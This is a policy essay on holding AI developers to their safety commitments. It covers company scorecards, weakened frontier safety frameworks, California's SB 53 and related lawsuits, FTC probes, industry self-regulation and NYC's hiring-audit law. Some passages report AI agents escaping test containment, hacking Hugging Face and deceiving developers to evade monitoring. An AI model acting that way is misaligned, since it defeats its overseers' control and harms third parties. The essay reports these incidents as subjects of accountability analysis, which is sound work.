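The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

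The scores also can't show whether a promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, for example, but they have a commercial reason to do that even without a promise.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it has been met. They also want promises to fit each company's business, since some of the companies that promised to guard model weights hardly develop models. Finally, they recommend public verification, for example a report six months after signing on what the company has done about each commitment. This would largely solve the problem of undisclosed practices, because a company that left a commitment out of its report would have broken a promise.

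### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The wording of the Seoul commitments is more demanding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main clauses. Signatories agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so an outsider can't easily tell when this duty applies.

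The 20 signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone can check that promise because it specifies a document and a deadline. Eight of the signatories had still not published a framework by November 2025.

The following year brought little sign of progress. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found frameworks from only twelve developers, five of which had never issued a second version. The Future of Life Institute lists two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), among the companies that still had no framework in June 2026.

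The best-documented dispute about the Seoul commitments concerns timing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* reports that on 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered this an "experimental" release. Critics told Fortune (2025) that Google had broken the promises it made to the White House and in Seoul. Google published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of the month.

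In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI (2025). They called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that Google wouldn't confirm whether government bodies had tested the model. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute. But Google had given the institute access only after the release.

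The critics have the better argument about the purpose of the commitments, because the public used the model for weeks before anyone outside Google could read about its safety tests. But the wording gives Google a defence. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, leaves open whether an experimental release counts as deployment, and calls for independent evaluators only "as appropriate". The parliamentarians seem to have recognised the problem, since they asked Google to set a timetable for future reports. The rewritten clause above would have settled the dispute, because it covers previews and makes the record due on the day of release.

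### Where the scorecards disagree

Several groups now grade AI companies, and they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an index of company grades about twice a year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks themselves.

| | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues |
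|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether companies kept eight promises | Whether companies' safety practices are good enough | The quality of published frameworks |
| Companies | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Criteria | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 37 indicators in six areas, graded A to F | 65 criteria |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 | Public documents, news reports, test results and a company survey, up to June 2026 | The frameworks' text |

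In the institute's summer 2026 index, Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66 out of 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The four companies finish in nearly the same order in the Wang study, but OpenAI's 83 per cent there looks far better than its 2.28 here. The results are compatible because OpenAI had published evidence for most of what it promised in 2023, but the institute's reviewers thought its practices in 2026 fell well short of what was needed.

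Wang and colleagues used fixed criteria and weighted every indicator equally, while the institute sent its evidence to seven experts, who graded the areas they knew about and decided which indicators mattered most. The institute's method lets a reviewer give a serious failure more weight than a missing document, but it makes the grades harder for others to reproduce. The experts didn't always agree on how to treat missing evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

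The Future of Life Institute's survey can uncover things that a search of public documents would miss. OpenAI, for example, answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Under the Wang method, a company with no policy and a company with a secret one would both score zero. But only five of the nine companies returned the survey, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it.

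Some of its indicators reward agreement with the institute. Companies get credit for completing the survey and for endorsing a statement the institute organised in 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. That complaint may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework after promising one in Seoul.

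Stelling and colleagues avoid some of these problems by judging only the text, but a company can score well with an excellent framework that it ignores. Their results also aren't fully independent of the institute's, because SaferAI, the research group linked to their work, supplied the institute with indicators and evidence on safety frameworks. A company that does badly on both assessments may therefore have been judged twice on much the same criteria.

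### Revising a promise before it binds

All these scorecards judge a company against a text or a standard at one point in time. A company can improve its record of keeping promises by changing them, and it has most reason to do so shortly before a promise becomes expensive. These are some of the revisions that Zhu documents:

| Company and date | Earlier version | Later version | Company's explanation |
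|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Will continue to enable outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at the company's discretion | None for this change |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, with twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example | The same threshold without a number | It had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Will pause training if it lacks the required security | Will delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead | Some risks need action by the whole industry |
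| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | At least every twelve months | To match "regulatory obligations" |
| Meta, April 2026 | High-risk models: "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Listed in the change log |
| xAI, June 2026 | A dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on a named test | Risks must be acceptable, with no number | None |

Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism. The company argued that it was replacing its old promises with "difficult but still achievable" ones and setting out separately what the whole industry should do. If one careful company pauses while its rivals carry on, the pause may do little for safety and leave the most advanced work to others. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute replied that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also criticised OpenAI, whose 2025 framework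 lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If every company reserves that right, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

Anthropic deserves credit for announcing that it was dropping its promise to pause. But it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable because it would apply when pausing was hard. Anthropic said in the announcement that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels" of risk, so outsiders never found out whether it would have paused.

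Other revisions are easier to defend. Meta's old framework also told staff to reduce a high-risk model's danger to a moderate level, and the new one requires strong evidence that the safeguards will withstand attack, so the new wording is less of a reversal than it sounds. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may have learned that its original promise was badly designed, or may have changed the public text without changing its internal practice. They argue that outsiders struggle to distinguish adaptation from weakening without a change log.

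Zhu tried to measure how much outsiders can learn from the companies' own explanations, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are counted as changes. In Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, strengthened commitments outnumbered weakened ones by ten to six.

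Companies explained eight of the revisions, but left 30 per cent of the significant changes out of those explanations. They mentioned another 34 per cent only vaguely, for example by naming a group of commitments without saying whether they had been strengthened or weakened. They failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings clearly, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Companies omitted both kinds at about the same rate, so the difference comes almost entirely from vague mentions. xAI explained none of its four revisions.

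These percentages are approximate. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' codes also differed fairly often on whether a company had announced a change clearly or vaguely. Zhu has published the passages behind each decision, so readers can check the coding.

Companies sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an altered file that was still labelled version 1.1. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, but the replacement covered only models that exceed them. Someone who had downloaded the framework in February could not have told from the version number that it had changed.

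### A notice-and-reasons rule

California law already requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must keep a change log explaining how and why they revised their framework, and must send each update to the AI Office within five business days. A general paragraph about the company's new approach could satisfy either rule, so Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction.

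That would make revisions visible, but usually after they had taken effect. A company that wants outsiders to rely on its promises could go further and adopt this rule:

1. It publishes a marked-up copy of the framework and a list that labels each material change as stronger, weaker or new.
2. It gives a separate reason for every weakening. Microsoft, for example, would have to name the regulation that led it to halve the frequency of its reviews.
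3. A weakening takes effect 60 days after the notice, and the company answers the main objections before then. A strengthening can take effect at once.
4. The old version continues to apply to any model that the company has already begun to test under it.
5. Every edit gets a new version number, and all old versions stay online.
6. The executive responsible for the framework signs the notice.

Developers will object that 60 days is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months. A faulty test might also hold up a harmless model. The rule could allow a company to suspend a test immediately if an outside reviewer confirms in writing that the test is faulty and the company publishes the confirmation the same day. A competitor's earlier release shouldn't be grounds for using this exception.

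A stricter rule may also lead companies to promise less. That would be a loss if they dropped useful safeguards, but a smaller one if they dropped promises they never expected to keep. The paperwork is a weaker objection, since Anthropic has already published marked-up copies for five of its revisions. It didn't publish one for the February 2026 version, which removed the pause and made more significant changes than any other revision Zhu traced.

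## Attaching consequences to a broken commitment

A company that breaks even a precise promise may lose nothing unless somebody can make it pay. These are the main ways to do that, roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Has anyone used it on an AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law that binds a company to its own framework | State attorney general | The company didn't follow its framework, or misled the public about it | Complaints, but no announced penalty |
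| Deception law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, sometimes consumers | A misleading claim that matters to consumers | Yes, and an FTC probe of Anthropic and OpenAI is open |
| Signing the EU Code of Practice | European Commission | A breach of the AI Act itself | Requests for information, but no fine |
| Procurement and customer contracts | The customer | A contract term, a breach and usually a loss | No known case over a safety framework |
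| Statements to investors | Securities regulators and investors | A false statement that matters to investors, and often intent | Yes, for exaggerated claims about using AI |
| Expulsion from an industry body | The other members | Whatever the body's rules require | No known expulsion |
| Publicity | Anyone | Nothing in advance, though a false accusation can lead to a libel suit | Often |

The order is debatable because the EU can impose far larger fines than any of the state framework laws allows, but those laws make a company's own commitments binding, which signing the Code does not.

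### Laws that bind a company to its own framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and risks from the company's internal use of its models. Only the attorney general can sue, and can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

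A developer can defend a misleading statement by showing that it spoke in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time. The law provides no such defence for failing to follow the framework, so the attorney general shouldn't have to prove that the developer meant to break its promise or that anyone was hurt.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, and its framework duties begin in January 2028. Of the three laws, only California's is currently in force.

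California will have trouble finding violations of SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires could check a company's framework against its published test results, but they would still need a subpoena or an insider to learn what happened inside the company.

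The law's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the definition did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

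The duty to follow the framework is separate from the duty to report incidents. A company that promised to contain its models during testing could therefore violate SB 53 by letting one escape, even if it had no duty to report the escape.

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework at the time called for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI put the model in that category, but the Midas Project found no sign of the safeguards.

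OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

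If a developer can settle the meaning of its framework in the same document that announces a release, it can excuse almost any breach. The Midas Project is therefore right that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand, though a court might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule.

The second accusation, in September, is easier to check. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. OpenAI promised in it to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI assessed the models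 under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It described the older document as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices meet regulatory requirements. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but that would probably not be enough, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks, and of the results, by the day they deploy a new model.

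SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. The maximum penalty is $3 million if each of the three releases was one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counts separately, for a total of 12 violations.

In February, California Attorney General Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no penalty under SB 53 since. But on 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and the security of its test environments, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused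 to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI company has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may be true, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI withheld information from investigators.

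The older laws may also allow larger penalties. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court approved a penalty of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 242,000 violations.

### Deception law and the FTC

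The FTC can act against businesses anywhere in the United States for deceiving consumers. It must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices, but it doesn't have to prove intent. Since the late 1990s it has used this authority against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even when no law required those policies. It could use the same authority against AI companies that break their own safety frameworks.

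Breaking a promise isn't always deceptive. A company that openly weakens its framework before a release may have told consumers nothing false. The FTC might also struggle to show that someone who uses a chatbot to write emails chose it for its policy on biological weapons. It can instead argue that a practice is unfair, whether or not the company made a promise. To do so, it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh.

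The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It typically obtains a 20-year order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. An AI developer's first settlement might therefore look lenient but expose it to large penalties if it breaks another promise.

The FTC has already used deception law against smaller AI businesses. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI could matter much more. Ruberry (2026) reported it in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House.

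In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. It sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported on 26 October that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. This is the latest known step, and no public complaint or settlement has followed.

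States can act under their own deception laws even if a company has satisfied the FTC. On 1 June Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they launched ChatGPT deceptively and ignored safety warnings. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, complaining that the company had not confirmed that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated.

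### Signing the EU Code of Practice

A signatory that ignores one of the measures in the EU's Code of Practice can no longer rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, and has to satisfy the Commission in another way. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, so to impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act. When setting the amount, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account.

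When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act. This gives the Code an advantage over a purely voluntary promise, because a developer that withdraws from it still has the underlying legal duty.

### Contracts and investors

A customer can turn a developer's public promise into a contract term. A hospital that buys access to a model could require the developer to follow its own published framework and announce any weakening of it in advance. If the developer didn't, the hospital could leave and get a refund. Only the hospital could enforce this, but it wouldn't need to persuade a regulator to act. Individual subscribers usually have to accept terms the developer wrote.

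Governments can demand more than most customers. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, and an insider who reports the lie can receive a share. The Justice Department has used the law against contractors that exaggerated their cybersecurity.

Customers enforce the commitments they want kept, which may not be the ones the public needs. In February 2026, Anthropic faced a consequence for keeping its commitments when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

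Breaking a promise to investors can cost a company more. In the United States, investors who sue over a false statement must usually prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless, but not if the statement was in the official document for a public share offering. If Anthropic describes its safety practices in such a document, investors who lose money could sue over a careless error as well as a lie.

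In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. Its case against Vale, a Brazilian mining company, is closer to one about a broken safety promise. Vale had assured investors that its dams were safe before one collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $55.9 million to settle the case.

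Vague promises carry less legal risk for a company than specific ones. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over the chief executive's violations of the company's ethics code, because the code expressed aspirations rather than facts. Even when such a suit succeeds, it compensates shareholders, and people harmed by a model may get nothing.

### Industry bodies

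The American chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Its trade association required members to follow codes on pollution, safety and other subjects. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using federal data on toxic releases and accounting for each chemical's toxicity and each plant's size.

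Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, did not improve their environmental performance faster than other chemical companies, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. The trade association that ran the program could expel members for ignoring its codes but had not done so, and it did not require outside checks. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

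Later research on the programme found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, by the same researchers, found that the programme reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds. One plausible explanation is that a company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from its pollution. An AI industry body might likewise be better at preventing the theft of model weights than harm to people outside its member companies.

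The US nuclear industry gave its members stronger reasons to comply. It founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO teams, which include engineers from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The utilities' chief executives hear how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut a plant down reinforces both incentives.

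*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how this worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant's management for years, but management could ignore them until the regulator acted. In 1987 the regulator ordered a shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the company's directors, and the two top executives soon left.

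American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in 2002. The improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because regulation also became stricter. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there were no outsiders for comparison. The public can't judge INPO's inspections, because in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to keep INPO's reports secret.

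The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest equivalent in AI, but it has announced no inspections of its members. Its members don't need a licence to operate, so a bad grade from their peers would have much weaker consequences. A legislature could strengthen those consequences by requiring developers to insure against serious accidents, since insurers would then want to see the grades.

### The antitrust limit

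AI companies that enforce promises against one another may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class.

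In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the leaders' public statements amounted to an agreement, which is difficult if each company remained free to set its own pace. No ruling has been reported.

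A good motive might not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected any defense that competition itself was dangerous.

Expelling a member is easier to defend. In 1985 the Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a stationery shop was not automatically illegal, partly because nobody had shown that the cooperative controlled something its competitors needed. An AI body could more safely expel a company for hiding test results than for releasing a model too soon, particularly if the company could stay in business without membership. Published rules and a hearing before independent judges would also help.

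Companies face less legal risk when they ask the government to set the rules. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to that. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed arrangement before they start. An agreement to pause together would do the most to protect a cautious company from its rivals, but it is also the kind of agreement most exposed to a lawsuit.

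### Publicity

Anyone can publicise a broken promise, but the company decides whether to respond. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune then reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount, but the publicity could not force OpenAI to provide it.

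Research on other industries suggests that a bad reputation costs a company most when it has harmed the people it does business with. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that companies punished for misleading investors lost over seven times as much through damage to their reputations as through legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, so little or none of the loss was reputational.

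Customers may therefore leave an AI developer that lies about how it uses their data, but care less about one that skips a test for biological weapons. For promises that mainly protect people other than customers, publicity is most useful for alerting an official who can impose a penalty.

### The deterrence sum

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people weigh the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. For a company thinking of breaking a promise, the sum is:

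> Expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of action once detected × penalty

Nobody knows how likely a broken AI commitment is to be detected or punished. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light. If outsiders detect a third of broken AI commitments and an authority acts on 30 per cent of those, the chance of punishment is 10 per cent.

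Suppose that a developer skips a promised test to release a model two weeks early, and the model adds 10 per cent to its revenue during those weeks. The table compares the gain with the maximum penalties for a company at about the $500 million threshold and for one a hundred times larger:

| | $500 million revenue | $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $1.9 million | $192 million |
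| Illinois maximum for a first violation | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.002%) |
| EU maximum, at 3% of turnover | $15 million | $1.5 billion |
| Expected Illinois penalty at a 10% chance | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected EU penalty at a 10% chance | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| Chance of an Illinois penalty needed to cancel the gain | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| Chance of an EU penalty needed to cancel the gain | 13% | 13% |

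For the smaller company, the EU's €15 million floor applies instead whenever it is worth more than $15 million.

The Illinois penalty is too small to deter either company, even if punishment is certain. For the larger one, $1 million is about ten minutes of revenue. At a 10 per cent chance of punishment, Illinois would have to prove about 1,900 separate violations, each at the maximum penalty, to cancel the larger company's gain. The EU's fine grows with the company's size, so the same chance of punishment deters both. That chance has to reach 13 per cent even with the maximum fine, and a typical fine is likely to be well below the maximum.

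Legislators chose these low caps. SB 53's maximum penalty was $10 million before amendments cut it to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even $10 million would have been too low for the larger company.

The calculation leaves out legal fees, the time executives spend on a case and any loss of customers. It also counts the extra revenue as profit without subtracting the cost of running the model. Some companies would keep an unprofitable promise because their staff believe in it. These factors could change the result for the smaller company, but are less likely to close a gap of nearly $192 million.

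A court order can be a better deterrent than a fixed fine, because delaying a company's next release by two weeks would cost the company about as much as it gained by breaking its commitment, whatever the company's size. SB 53 provides only for penalties, but in the case against OpenAI, Bonta is seeking an order under older California laws. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model.

### Do enforceable promises get weaker?

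The main objection is that companies will promise less if they can be punished for breaking their word. Research on financial disclosure supports it. In 1995 Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over their forecasts. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that high-technology companies then issued more forecasts. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies gave investors less information after being sued.

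The evidence from AI is mixed. When Microsoft cut its framework reviews from every six months to every twelve, it cited regulatory obligations, and the new interval matches California's legal minimum. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened some of their commitments in 2025, before any of these state laws took effect, so companies also do so without a legal threat. And OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with the law, covers loss of control, which its voluntary framework leaves out.

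Legislators can limit the retreat by setting a minimum. SB 53 already requires developers to address ten subjects but, as in Illinois, lets them choose their own danger thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices that will shape California's risk management for years.

The report also describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, which is a reasonable argument for modest penalties at first. If large fines had led companies to publish empty frameworks, the state would have learned less. But the argument works only if companies publish what they promised, and the missing risk tiers suggest that a $1 million penalty may not be enough to make them do so.

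More inspection may help as much as larger fines. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. The plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had poor records or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. The study was observational, and a factory's promise to audit itself is simpler than an AI safety framework. Still, it suggests that a state should hire people to check the frameworks before relying on a higher maximum fine.

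A lower penalty for companies that report their own breaches would also give them more reason to be honest. A developer that skips a test and discloses it the same day could pay a tenth of what it would owe for hiding the omission. The full penalty would have to be a percentage of revenue, because a tenth of a fixed $1 million fine would be too little to deter the largest companies.

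## Checking an overseer's account against independent evidence

Penalties don't deter anyone unless someone finds the breaches, and an overseer's own records won't show the ones it missed. In her *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told a city council committee that the department had received few complaints about Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software. Her statement was probably true, but state auditors reported in December 2025 that most of their test complaints had never reached the department.

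A committee that had only the testimony could reasonably have concluded that employers were obeying the law. More questions might not have helped, because the department couldn't count complaints it never received. The committee needed evidence that the department didn't control. Such evidence can come from re-performance (independently repeating an overseer's check to see whether the result is the same), incident reports, whistleblowers or outside researchers.

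### Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

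The rules specify what an audit must report, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. A company that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore consider itself exempt. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months.

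For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because some may have used no such tool and others may have decided theirs was exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because one can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer is obeying the law. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a worse result could also have stopped using its tool or decided the law didn't cover it.

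The city could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring every large employer to file a short statement of which tools it uses and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. Inspectors could then check those statements.

### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, the state's elected chief auditor, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

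The comptroller's staff also repeated one of the department's own checks, a review of the published audits of 32 companies. The department had found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. One company could have several violations, so the count doesn't show what share of the companies broke the law. Some of the potential violations might also turn out to be lawful after a full investigation. Still, the gap between one and 17 is too large to be explained by ordinary differences of opinion.

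DLA Piper adds that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about potential violations. The people who gave the department this job share some of the blame. Mayuga had testified that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this.

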